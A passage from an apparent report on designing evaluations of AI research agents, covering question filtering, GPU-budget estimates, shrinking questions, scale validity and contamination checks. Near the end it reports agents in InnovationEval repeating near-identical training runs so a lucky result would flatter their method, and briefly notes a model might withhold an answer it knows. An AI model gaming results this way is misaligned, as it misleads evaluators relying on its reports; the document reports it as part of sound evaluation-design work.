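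Next, GPT-4o tried to answer each remaining question, and a second model, o4-mini, judged the question and the attempt. A question passed if it was clear, solvable in principle and objectively checkable, and if the estimated chance that GPT-4o's answer was right was 40% or less. Human reviewers then read the remaining questions, along with answers from three other models, and removed duplicates and questions that were nearly trivial or off topic. For many sites, they took the questions with the most community votes.

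Designers of machine learning evaluations could apply these filters in the same order, so that people read only the questions that pass the cheaper checks. Votes also help show that somebody wants the answer, and workshop calls and surveys have no equivalent. Requiring an objectively checkable answer suits mathematics questions but could exclude open questions such as the one about poetry.

Open-problem lists are also far too short for such strict filtering. If the 339 entries in the table of Nanda's problems passed the first stage at the same rate as the Stack Exchange questions, 1.13%, about four would be left. Designers who use lists therefore have to repair weak questions that Nie and colleagues could discard, and they need experts to do it. Just reading the 339 problems and deciding which to keep would take about 57 hours at ten minutes each.

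## Estimating how much computing a question needs

Lists and surveys of open questions rarely include how much computing each question needs, and a researcher who suggests one may never have worked it out. Designers therefore usually have to estimate it themselves. If the work is mostly training models, they can do this in a few minutes by estimating the computing for one training run and multiplying by the number of runs a convincing answer would need.

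### One training run

Training a language model takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, where an operation is one addition or multiplication and a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction counts.

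The running time is the total number of operations divided by the number a GPU performs per second. This speed should be what the GPU achieves in practice, which is usually well below the manufacturer's stated maximum.

Suppose a GPU achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a good speed for an H100. Training a model of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens takes 1.86 × 10^18 operations, or about 1.3 GPU-hours. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^20 operations, or about 188 GPU-hours. The larger model has 12 times as many parameters but takes about 145 times as much computation, because it also trains on 12 times as many tokens. If the number of tokens stays proportional to the number of parameters, halving the size of the model cuts the computation to a quarter.

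The speed is the least certain part of this estimate. OpenRSI lists the GPU-hours for six model sizes in its pre-training task, so we can compare them with the formula's results at the speed assumed above.

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPUs | Listed GPU-hours | Formula's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 2.9 billion | 8 | 17.6 | 6.7 |
| 837 million | 3.6 billion | 8 | 27.6 | 12.6 |
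| 998 million | 5.0 billion | 8 | 31.0 | 20.7 |
| 1.385 billion | 10.6 billion | 32 | 302.5 | 60.9 |
| 1.935 billion | 14.8 billion | 32 | 286.2 | 119 |
| 2.545 billion | 18.6 billion | 128 | 2,932.1 | 197 |

The listed figures are 1.5 to 15 times as high as the formula's. The gap is largest for the largest model, which trains on 128 GPUs. GPUs that share a run must keep exchanging results, and with a fairly small model this can waste much of their time. The listed hours may also include work other than training. Timing a few hundred steps of the real training script on the real hardware is more reliable than assuming a speed.

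GPU-hours on different processors aren't equivalent either. Zhou and colleagues set their caps for A100s, an older Nvidia processor with a theoretical maximum of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At a more realistic 1.5 × 10^14, the small model takes 3.4 GPU-hours instead of 1.3.

### From one run to a study

An answer normally needs many runs:

total = (conditions × seeds + tuning runs) × cost of one run × exploration factor.

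Conditions are the things the study compares, such as three training methods. Running each method with five seeds takes 15 final runs. Each method also needs suitable settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Otherwise, one method might do better only because the default settings suit it. Trying eight settings per method adds 24 tuning runs, for a total of 39.

| | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
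|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.3 GPU-hours | 188 GPU-hours |
| 39 runs | 50 GPU-hours (2.1 GPU-days) | 7,313 GPU-hours (305 GPU-days) |
| 39 runs, times three for exploration | 151 GPU-hours (6.3 GPU-days) | 21,938 GPU-hours (914 GPU-days) |

The factor of three allows for crashed runs, abandoned ideas and early experiments that only help the agent choose later ones. It is a guess and could easily be too low for an unfamiliar question. On A100s at the slower speed, the small study would take about 400 GPU-hours, twice the academic cap of 200.

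Agents differ in how much tuning they do. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine learning tasks, gives agents 24 hours to submit improvements and see how they score. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, Claude Fable 5.1 changed only the settings of an existing method in 7% of rounds, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real difference is probably smaller, because Fable sometimes tested several variants privately before submitting one. A budget fitted to one model's habits could favour that model, so it makes more sense to budget for the tuning a careful researcher would do.

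Agents can also save computing by making their trial runs shorter than the final runs. One task in Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) gives an agent 24 hours on one H100 to improve a program that trains a language model. For the final score, the program trains for 30 minutes on each of three new seeds. The agent must keep the last hour for packaging its work, which leaves time for about 46 half-hour trials. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials, so many must have been shorter. It still finished behind most of the other models. Short trials are a sensible way to discard bad ideas, but the budget also has to cover full-length runs of the best ones.

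Designers with enough money can run trials instead of relying only on estimates. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, collected from about 60 AI researchers. Reviewers first check that each proposed task has a realistic budget. Later, four leading agents each attempt the task three times within that budget, which is at most 12 H100-hours per attempt. The trials can use up to 144 H100-hours per task, but they show whether agents can get anything done in the time allowed.

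### Seeds and the size of the effect

The number of seeds depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. For a comparison of two conditions, the usual approximation is

seeds per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (seed variation ÷ effect)².

Seed variation is the standard deviation of the results when only the seed changes, and the effect is the true difference between the conditions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists.

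If the effect is the same size as the seed variation, each condition needs about 16 seeds. If the effect is twice as large, each condition needs about four. The formula treats the seed variation as known, but an agent usually has to estimate it from the same few runs, so the numbers are closer to 17 and 6.

The five seeds in the illustration are therefore enough to detect only effects about twice the seed variation or larger. To detect an effect half that size, the study would need 51 final runs instead of 15. With the same tuning and exploration, the small model's total would rise from 151 GPU-hours to about 290.

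Nobody knows the effect size before doing the research, but designers can decide on the smallest effect that would matter. They can then estimate how much results vary across random seeds by running a simple baseline several times. Yi and Gosai include such reruns in their checks.

The effects can be small, as in the training contest in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. To claim a record, an agent must train its method on eight fixed seeds and reach an average error below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the nominal target of 3.28. That margin leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. An agent would need about 17 seeds per method to reliably detect an improvement of that size, but only about three to detect one four times as large.

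Agents can reduce the computing needed by testing two methods on the same seed. Prime Intellect found that in 42 of about 100 runs, agents discovered that using the same seed twice gave slightly different results, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so a shared seed makes small differences between the methods easier to detect. But this saving isn't reliable enough to count on in estimates, because if the methods differ a lot, the same seed may improve one method's result and worsen the other's.

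### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula works best for training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, uses the same arithmetic but far fewer tokens. At the speed in the illustration, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about three GPU-hours. Testing the model afterwards may take longer. Memory can also be a problem. Adjusting all 7 billion parameters in the usual way takes over 100 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU holds.

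In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts often takes longer than learning from them, because the model writes one token at a time, which uses the GPU inefficiently. The attempts may also get longer as training goes on, so a short pilot run will give a better estimate than a formula.

Some studies don't involve training. An agent might instead compare a model's answers to thousands of prompts, or record the model's internal activity as it processes them. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, but the GPU may again run far below its usual speed. The total computing needed depends mainly on the number of prompts.

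The agent's own model usage can cost more than the GPUs. In the language-model task from Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra's usage cost $589, while 24 H100-hours at an assumed $3 each would cost $72. Another Vals AI task uses no GPU. The agent has 12 hours to improve the software around a fixed model that grades web apps, and usage still cost between $8 and $547, depending on which model ran the agent.

How long a study takes depends on how many GPUs the agent can use at once, as well as on the total GPU-hours. The small study's 151 GPU-hours would take 6.3 days on one GPU, or 19 hours on eight if the agent can keep them all busy, which is difficult when each experiment depends on the result of the last. One run of the larger model would take nearly eight days on a single GPU, longer than the six-day limit in the shadow evaluations.

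Some agents keep improving when given extra days. In the training contest, Claude Fable 5's best run had closed about 41% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours and 82% after nearly nine days. By contrast, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which allows one GPU for up to 24 hours, found that an agent using the older GPT-5 stopped improving after about nine hours.

### Budgets in use in 2026

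*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a set of seven tasks on a single A100, has the smallest GPU budget of the evaluations in the table. These all use verifiable tasks, but an open question would have to fit within the same limits.

| Evaluation | Budget for one attempt | GPU-hours | Open questions that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, grading software | 12 hours, no GPU | 0 | How prompts, tools or memory affect an existing model |
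| Kampa and colleagues | 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 | 0.7 to 2 | How very small models learn from small datasets |
| Yi and Gosai | Up to 12 H100-hours | 12 | Why one change to a working method helps, if runs are short |
| Vals AI, language-model training | 24 hours on one H100 | 24 | Comparisons of a few training methods, using half-hour runs |
| Vals AI, further training | 30 hours on 16 RTX PRO 6000s, plus $100 of model credit | 480 | What fine-tuning changes in a medium-sized model |
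| Prime Intellect | Up to eight days on eight H200s | 1,536 | Small effects in models of about 124 million parameters, with many seeds |
| OpenRSI, pre-training | 18,432 H100-hours | 18,432 | Whether a finding holds as models grow to 2.5 billion parameters |

At the low end, one task from Kampa and colleagues gives the agent 40 minutes to train a model on about a million characters of Shakespeare. A version of the poetry question with four kinds of text and five seeds needs 20 runs, which would take all 40 minutes if each run took two, leaving no time for tuning. Agents have to train from scratch in six of the seven tasks. The exception is labelling every pixel in a photograph, where the designers supply pretrained models because a competitive one would take too long to train. Designers of open questions can also supply pretrained models, which makes many questions about existing models feasible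 with little computing.

Small budgets also let designers repeat the test. The budgets for the seven tasks total seven GPU-hours, so an agent can attempt every task five times in at most 35 GPU-hours. Kampa and colleagues could test seven agents this way in no more than 245 GPU-hours.

With 12 to 24 GPU-hours, an agent can compare methods if each run takes minutes. The small study in the illustration would not fit, since its 39 planned runs alone take 50 GPU-hours. On the pre-training tasks Yi and Gosai describe, no model closed, on average, more than 6.2% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. They cite agents stopping early and testing the wrong ideas as reasons, but the 12-hour cap may also have made these tasks harder. Synthetic Sciences, the startup with 25 open problems, also allows 12 hours per problem, so its questions need similarly short runs.

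With 1,536 GPU-hours, an agent could repeat the small study ten times. Other evaluators have run versions of the same training contest with much less computing. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI used one H100 for under a day, and the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s, or roughly 520 GPU-hours. Such different budgets are possible because each run takes little computing. A question about a 1.5-billion-parameter model has a much higher minimum, because a single run would take 188 GPU-hours.

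Questions about scale need the largest budgets. *从「刷榜」到「做科研」* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, describes OpenRSI's pre-training task, in which the agent must find one set of rules for adjusting parameters that works across all six model sizes. Training every size once takes 3,597 GPU-hours, so the budget covers about five complete attempts. The largest model uses over 80% of those hours, so the agent can test many ideas on the smaller ones. 机器之心 reports that exceeding the budget results in a score of zero, so the agent must also accurately estimate how much computing its experiments need.

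Few designers can pay for the computing that the most expensive sample task from OpenRSI needs. One run takes about as much as Yi and Gosai would need to give 13 models three attempts at each of their 45 tasks, even if every attempt used its full 12 hours.

A larger budget doesn't always make a question more interesting. Zhou and colleagues had one scaffold write proposals on three topics under each of their three budgets. As the budget grew, the robot control proposals went from simulation alone to simulation plus 240 trials on a real robot. The interpretability proposals went from analysing existing tools without any training to studying models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. On tool use, the agent kept the same kind of experiment, added more tests, and planned to use only 740 of the 2,000 GPU-hours. The evidence is thin, with one proposal per topic and budget and no experiments run, but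 it suggests asking, before choosing a larger budget, which experiment the extra GPU-hours would make possible.

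## Screening out or shrinking questions that cost too much

A designer with several hundred candidate questions can't afford to estimate the cost of each one carefully. It is better to remove most of them with cheap filters and pay to check only the few that remain. If a good question is too expensive, the designer can ask a smaller version of it, though its answer may differ from the original's.

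| Filter | Cost per question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on hardware, data and run time | Almost nothing | Requirements that the source doesn't mention |
| A language model's estimate | Cents to a few dollars | Plausible mistakes, especially ones the model makes itself |
| An expert's estimate | Minutes or hours of the expert's time | Failed attempts and software trouble |
| A pilot run | Minutes to days, plus computing | Anything after the point where the pilot stops |

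### From 1,387 papers to five tasks

ResearchGym, released by Garikaparthi and colleagues in February 2026, builds each task from a conference paper that introduced a new method. Its designers delete that method from the paper's code, keep the data, the scoring program and the older methods, and ask an agent to beat the older methods. These tasks are verifiable, but researchers could filter papers the same way to find open questions that fit on one GPU.

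The team began with 1,387 papers that four conferences had selected as highlights or for talks in 2025. GPT-5 read each paper and filled in a form, with entries for public code, the kind of evaluation and the GPU memory required. The team then applied rules to remove surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. They assessed the remaining 90 papers by hand and kept five.

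Cost wasn't the only reason for the rejections by hand, since the team also wanted varied topics and room for new ideas. But some papers had passed the automatic filter even though nobody could have run them within the limits:

| Subject of the paper | Problem that the team found by hand |
|---|---|
| Explaining how image generators work | It needed much more GPU capacity than the filter had detected |
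| Keeping a model's answers faithful to retrieved documents | Its 7-billion-parameter models exceeded the memory limit, and compressing them would have changed the baseline scores |
| Detecting objects in 3D | The data took up over 300 gigabytes and required an application for access |
| Recognizing unfamiliar kinds of image | Training and testing could not reliably finish in 12 to 24 hours |

GPT-5 was told to leave an entry blank if the paper didn't state the figure. This avoids invented numbers, but it lets through papers that don't mention their hardware, and some of their experiments needed more than 48 gigabytes of memory. A memory limit also doesn't restrict training time, because a model that fits on a small GPU may still take days to train.

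The five remaining papers cover splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images with captions, explaining predictions on time series, learning new kinds of image without forgetting old ones, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. Together they provide 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat a paper's problem on another dataset or in another setting. All of them run on one GPU within 24 hours. To check this, the team ran each paper's own method in the prepared code and got scores close to the published ones.

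An agent using GPT-5 then made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per attempt. It beat the strongest older method in 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt was on the time series task, where the agent scored 0.589 on one of the two measures, better than the deleted method's 0.463, but did worse on the other.

### Asking an expert or a language model

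Researchers who supply a question can often say immediately that getting the data requires an application or that training takes a week, so some designers set the budget with their help. But experts' time is limited, and designers would like a language model to do some of this work.

Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this in AlphaIdeaBench. In the main setting, agents wrote research proposals for the academic budget, which allows 200 GPU-hours on four A100s. Gemini 3.7 Flash then graded each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve points, four of which concern feasibility:

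- whether anyone could build the method
- whether the data is obtainable
- whether all the experiments fit the budget, including baselines and repeated runs
- whether the experiments could give credible evidence for or against the claim

A budget score of 1 means the plan clearly exceeds the budget, a 3 means only a small proof of concept would fit, and a 5 means the plan fits with plenty of room to spare. The judge sees the same limits as the agent and can look up prices online, so it can check the agent's cost estimates itself.

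Eight scaffolds, all running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, had average budget scores between 4.27 and 4.88. SciMON, which tended to propose too many ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), scored lowest. A designer who kept only plans that scored at least 4 would probably discard very few.

Perhaps nearly all the plans were affordable, or perhaps the judge was too lenient. Zhou and colleagues checked the novelty scores against human reviews of 600 papers but acknowledge that they have no human comparison for the feasibility scores. Gemini also wrote the proposals it was grading. If it underestimates the cost of a training run when planning, it may well make the same mistake when judging.

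The judge can give low scores. Proposals written by Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.80 on the budget, but they also averaged 1.51 for stating a clear problem and 1.93 for technical feasibility, so the judge may have been marking them down for being bad overall. A well-written plan that needs 800 GPU-hours but lists only 150 is harder to catch. Designers could test for this by taking 20 sound plans, making the model several times larger in half of them without changing the stated total, and counting how many of the altered plans the judge rejects.

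Proposals can still help designers see what a smaller budget would do to a question. The table sets out the nine proposals that one scaffold wrote for Zhou and colleagues at their three budgets:

| Topic | 20 GPU-hours | 200 GPU-hours | 2,000 GPU-hours | Planned use of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control | Tabletop tasks in simulation | Tasks that depend on contact and stiffness | Simulation and 240 trials on a real robot | 1,400 |
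| Interpretability | Existing sparse autoencoders, with no training | Sparse autoencoders for a 2-billion-parameter model | Reasoning in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters | 1,850 |
| Tool use | Malicious instructions in tool output | The same problem, with different tests | The same problem, with more tests | 740 |

A tool-use question could therefore shrink to 20 GPU-hours and stay much the same, while the robot question would become a question about simulators. But these differences may be partly due to chance. When the same scaffold wrote two tool-use proposals for the same budget of 200 GPU-hours, one was about coordinating simultaneous tool calls and the other was about malicious instructions.

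### Pilot runs

A pilot run can reveal problems that an estimate would miss. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) used very short pilot runs to choose 48 tasks in which agents improve a published method using its original code. Automatic rules had left about 380 candidates. For each, a worker spent 15 to 20 minutes installing the software, finding the data and starting the training on one GPU. The team dropped a candidate if a step failed or if training would take more than 24 hours in total. About one in eight passed, and the screening took roughly 95 to 127 hours of work.

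These pilots revealed missing software and inaccessible data, but they tested only whether training could start. A program that starts normally can still run out of memory hours later or crash while saving the finished model. The total training time also remained an estimate.

Moukpe and colleagues later gave agents either four attempts of six hours each or two of 12 hours. A method that takes 20 hours to train could pass the 24-hour rule, but an agent would need a much faster GPU to finish training it within a single attempt of either length. GPT-5 improved on the published result in 49.0% of the 12-hour attempts, compared with 33.9% of the six-hour ones. But with the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 30.2% to 19.8% with the longer attempts, so a lack of time can't explain all the failures.

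For an open question, a useful pilot would be to run the most expensive experiment once, from start to finish, on the hardware the agent will use. In the poetry example, this means training the model on poetry and then testing its arithmetic. If the test takes longer than the training, the designers will find out before they pay for 20 runs.

Designers can also let agents make the pilot runs, as Scale AI does with three attempts by each of four agents. If any agent produces a good answer, the question fits the budget. If they all fail, the question may exceed the budget, or the agents may not be good enough yet.

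### Making a question smaller

The full poetry comparison needs 800 GPU-hours on the large model, and the academic cap is 200. There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Ask only part of the question.** Comparing poetry with prose alone takes 10 runs instead of 20, or 400 GPU-hours, which is still too much.
- **Use less data.** With a quarter of the text, each run takes about 10 GPU-hours and the full comparison takes 200. But a model that reads too little poetry may never get worse at arithmetic, and then the agent has nothing to explain.
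- **Use a smaller model.** At two GPU-hours per run, the comparison takes 40. The small model has to be able to do arithmetic in the first place, or it can't lose the skill.
- **Start from released checkpoints**, which are models that someone else has trained and published. *DataDecide* (2025) released models trained on 25 collections of text, in sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds. An agent could use them to find out whether a model's original training text affects how much arithmetic it forgets, and it wouldn't have to pay for the original training.

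In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues shrank the question of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They used a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion, so that each training run took less than two hours. They also checked that the teacher did better than random guessing and that the student had a lot of room to improve on it, because without both, the small version would have had little to do with the original problem.

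They measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible student's score − teacher's score).

The best possible student is the same model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model usage.

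Designers may replace the treatment or the outcome as well as the model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes proxy models from proxy treatments, such as fine-tuning a model on mathematics instead of including the mathematics in its original training. A proxy outcome replaces the result of interest with one that is easier to measure, such as prediction error instead of performance on a task. If a small study uses all three proxies and turns out to be wrong about the large model, it will be hard to tell which proxy was responsible.

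### When small-scale answers hold

Small experiments often predict the results of larger ones well enough to be useful. *DataDecide* ranked its 25 text collections by training 150-million-parameter models on them. For about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better at this size also did better at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time, but an 80% success rate still means about 60 wrong predictions across the 300 pairs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* cites a stronger case, where developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less computing.

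Predictions can also depend on how the small experiment is set up. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a 125-million-parameter model to rank 23 ways of preparing training data. They compared this ranking with one from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. When the small model was trained with a commonly used learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each training step, many datasets ranked differently at the two sizes. With a much lower learning rate, the rank correlation between the two sizes rose above 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement).

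Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of a single training step:

change in test error ≈ −(learning rate × alignment) + ½ × (learning rate)² × curvature.

Alignment is how well a step that reduces error on the training data also reduces error on the test data. Curvature is how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets larger. The curvature term depends on the square of the learning rate, so it almost disappears when the rate is very low, and the dataset with the better alignment ranks higher. At a higher rate, the same dataset can rank lower because its curvature is worse. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two datasets without any change in model size.

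An effect can also keep its direction but shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Some newer ones were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW on models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An agent that tested only small models could correctly report a large speedup that would hardly matter at larger sizes.

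Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, report complete reversals. Their agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours designing an image-recognition model, first with 5.8 million parameters and ten kinds of image, then with 22 million parameters and 100 kinds. Three choices that had raised accuracy on the small version lowered it on the larger one:

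| Setting | Small version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | Removing it added 0.68 points | Using it added 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing, which makes the target answers less certain | Removing it added 0.13 points | Using it added 0.30 points |
| Drop-path, which skips parts of the network at random during training | Removing it added 0.46 points | Removing it cost 0.60 points |

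The model and the images changed together, so either could have caused the reversals. The agent also never proposed testing how much its results varied between seeds, and a difference of 0.13 points could easily be chance. It kept its old settings for the larger version and rechecked them only after a person told it to, so the brief should include such a check if one is needed.

Methods that agents find on small models also have a mixed record on larger ones. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. But they tested a single idea, on different data, and suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from the model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also notes that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they work with. In a follow-up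 study, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The methods stayed effective on models up to 4.7 times larger, but this doesn't show that they would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

Only larger experiments can show whether a result from a small experiment holds at larger scale, and some abilities don't appear in small models at all. But an agent can do good research on a question about small models, so an evaluation of agents doesn't always need results that hold at larger scale. In that case, the brief should name the model size, and graders should mark down an agent whose claims go beyond what it tested.

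If the larger models matter, the budget can include a check on them. The small poetry comparison uses 40 of the 200 GPU-hours. One run of the large model on poetry and one on prose would take another 80, leaving 80 for tuning and mistakes. Two runs can't measure an effect precisely, but they would probably reveal a large reversal of the small-model result.

### What an agent's failure means

If a question can't be answered within the budget, every agent will fail, so designers can't fault an agent for failing or use the question to compare agents. The best protection is a known solution that someone has run within the same limits. Garikaparthi and colleagues had one for each of their five tasks, so the 14 unsuccessful attempts can't be explained by the lack of a method that fits those limits.

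But running a finished method is much easier than finding one, so the agent might still have needed more time. The team resumed the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10, and the results didn't improve. They also told the agent the main idea behind the deleted method, without giving it the code. On continual learning, it built a reasonable version that reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the strongest older method. This suggests that the main difficulty was carrying out the research, not a lack of ideas or budget.

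The low share of completed sub-tasks is less clear evidence. On the task of matching images with captions, the main sub-task alone used an average of $9.66 of the $10, so the agent had almost nothing left for the others. But a spent budget doesn't prove that a question was too large either. One agent waited more than eight hours for a training run that had already crashed, repeatedly checking a log file that had stopped changing.

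Open questions rarely come with a finished solution to rerun. In a shadow evaluation, the authors have an answer, but they may have used far more computing than the agent gets. Designers could ask the authors which few experiments would have been enough to convince them, then check that those experiments fit the budget. For other questions, a researcher could try to find an answer with the same computing and deadline as the agent. If graders accept the researcher's answer, an agent's failure on that question becomes much more informative.

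Paying a researcher to spend several days on every question would be expensive. Designers can instead wait until the agents have finished and pay for human attempts only at the questions that all of them failed, because one acceptable answer from any agent shows that a question can be answered within the budget.

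## Excluding questions whose answers are already known

A question that fits the budget is still useless as a test if someone has already answered it. The agent can repeat the known answer, and graders who don't recognize it will give the agent credit for research it didn't do. The answer could be in any of four places, and a check that works for one may not work for another.

| Where the answer is | What this could mean for the poetry question | Usual defences |
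|---|---|---|
| In the training data | The model learned from a paper on poetry and arithmetic | Unpublished questions, papers later than the knowledge cutoff, asking the model without tools |
| On the web | The agent finds that paper during the test | Unpublished questions, blocked or filtered web access |
| In a known result under another name | Someone showed the same effect with cookery text and spelling | Literature searches, expert review |
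| In private hands | A company ran the comparison and never wrote it up | Asking people who work on the subject |

### Answers in the training data

Designers often pick a paper that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Garikaparthi and colleagues used papers from 2025 conferences, but say only that these were likely later than the cutoffs of widely used models. They are right to be cautious, because authors often post a paper months before the conference, and some conferences make submissions public during review. A stated cutoff isn't exact either, since companies may use newer text in the last stages of training.

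Unpublished questions, such as those in shadow evaluations, are safer, but the researchers may have described their idea in a public talk, or another group may publish the same result before the test starts. The agent also sends the question to the model's developer in every prompt. Designers who want to reuse a question need the developer to agree not to train on those prompts.

Another check is to ask the model for the answer many times without giving it any tools. If it gives the answer with probability p on each try, then

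chance of missing it in n tries = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of recalling the answer on each try, 20 tries miss it 36% of the time and 60 tries miss it about 5% of the time. Sixty short replies cost very little compared with a pilot run. But an agent that works for days takes thousands of steps, so it may recall even an answer that it rarely remembers. A model that recalls the answer once in a thousand tries would pass the 60-try check 94% of the time. With the same chance at each of 3,000 steps, it would have a 95% chance of recalling the answer at least once. This is a rough illustration, because real steps aren't independent.

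The wording of the prompt also matters, because a model may describe a method accurately when given its name but not mention it when asked for ideas. Designers can ask about the method by name and include a few invented names to check whether the model makes up descriptions. For the poetry question, a model that guesses between "lost the skill" and "stopped using it" could easily be right by luck, so it would be better to ask for a detail that is hard to guess, such as how much retraining it took to restore the old accuracy. A model could also withhold an answer it knows, and asking repeatedly might not reveal this.

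### Answers on the web

Cutting off web access solves this problem if the block is complete. The only outside connection Prime Intellect allowed its agents was to the model's own interface. Some companies run web search on their own servers as part of that interface, so designers using this arrangement also need to turn the search off.

Filters are less reliable because results get copied. In January 2026, researchers published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training language models. A filter could block the paper's own page, but ScienceToStartup, a website about research papers, also carries the abstract, which gives away the main idea. Hugging Face's *SDPO* documents the method as part of TRL, a free library for training language models. An agent with no web access could still find the method if the designers had installed a recent version of TRL.

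The starting files can also contain the answer. Even after designers delete a new method from a paper's code, the repository's version history may still contain it. Paper Notes' *InnovatorBench* describes a benchmark of 20 tasks based on 14 papers. The benchmark's designers removed the version history along with the important code. A comment or an unused setting can still give a strong hint, so Garikaparthi and colleagues had people check the remaining files.

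### The same result under another name

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how neural networks lose old skills during new training, under the name "catastrophic forgetting". The idea of measuring how quickly a skill comes back is older, and psychologists who study human memory call the reduction in relearning time "savings". A designer who knew neither term might search for "poetry" and "arithmetic", find nothing useful, and conclude that nobody had worked on anything similar.

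Before searching for existing answers, designers can use a language model to restate each question in the vocabulary of several fields. To estimate how much the search misses, they can include some questions that they know have answers. Suppose the search finds answers to 16 of 20 such questions. If 30 of the 100 candidate questions also have published answers, designers should expect the search to miss about six of those.

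Experts can recognize a known result that a search would miss, but they tend to know their own field best. A specialist in language models may not know that statisticians answered a similar question decades ago. Two reviewers from different fields will probably find more of these results than two from the same field.

Almost every question resembles some published work, so reviewers also have to decide how much similarity should rule a question out. One way is to ask each reviewer to predict the answer from the published result alone. If they confidently agree, the research would probably add little. If they disagree, for example about whether a result on image models applies to language models, the question is still worth asking.

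### Answers known privately

Researchers often leave negative results unpublished. A company might have compared poetry with prose, found that both did the same damage, and never published the result. An agent normally can't find this out, although a company could in principle train a model on its own internal documents.

The private answer is more of a problem for the designers, who may pay for research that somebody has already done. It can also affect grading, because an agent that correctly finds no difference between the texts may look as though it failed to find one. Designers can agree with graders in advance on what evidence would make a negative result convincing.

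People who work on the subject may know about unpublished attempts, so it makes sense to ask them. But employees often can't discuss internal work, and a researcher who hasn't heard of an attempt may not know the right people. Asking many people also makes the question more likely to leak. In a shadow evaluation, however, a private answer is useful as long as nobody publishes it, because the authors can compare the agent's work with their own.

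### InnovationEval

InnovationEval tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a human one. Owen and Bye chose SDPO as the human technique because it was recent and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it. They also blocked web access.

SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning for problems that a program can check, such as writing code. A single score for each attempt gives little information about where the attempt went wrong, so SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model predicts the words of its attempt again with this feedback in its input, and is then trained to make similar predictions without the feedback.

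The agents had to beat a strong existing baseline by developing a new post-training technique, which is a way to train a model further after its original training. They didn't have to rediscover SDPO, so the designers could set the task without describing it. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than the lab-sized cap from Zhou and colleagues, and no internet access.

Owen and Bye measured how much of SDPO's gain over the baseline each agent achieved. Sol's method reached 35% on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The share dropped to 15% when they compared scores after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

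They had to inspect the submissions to get these figures. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would make the method look better. This can have a large effect. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's typical score.

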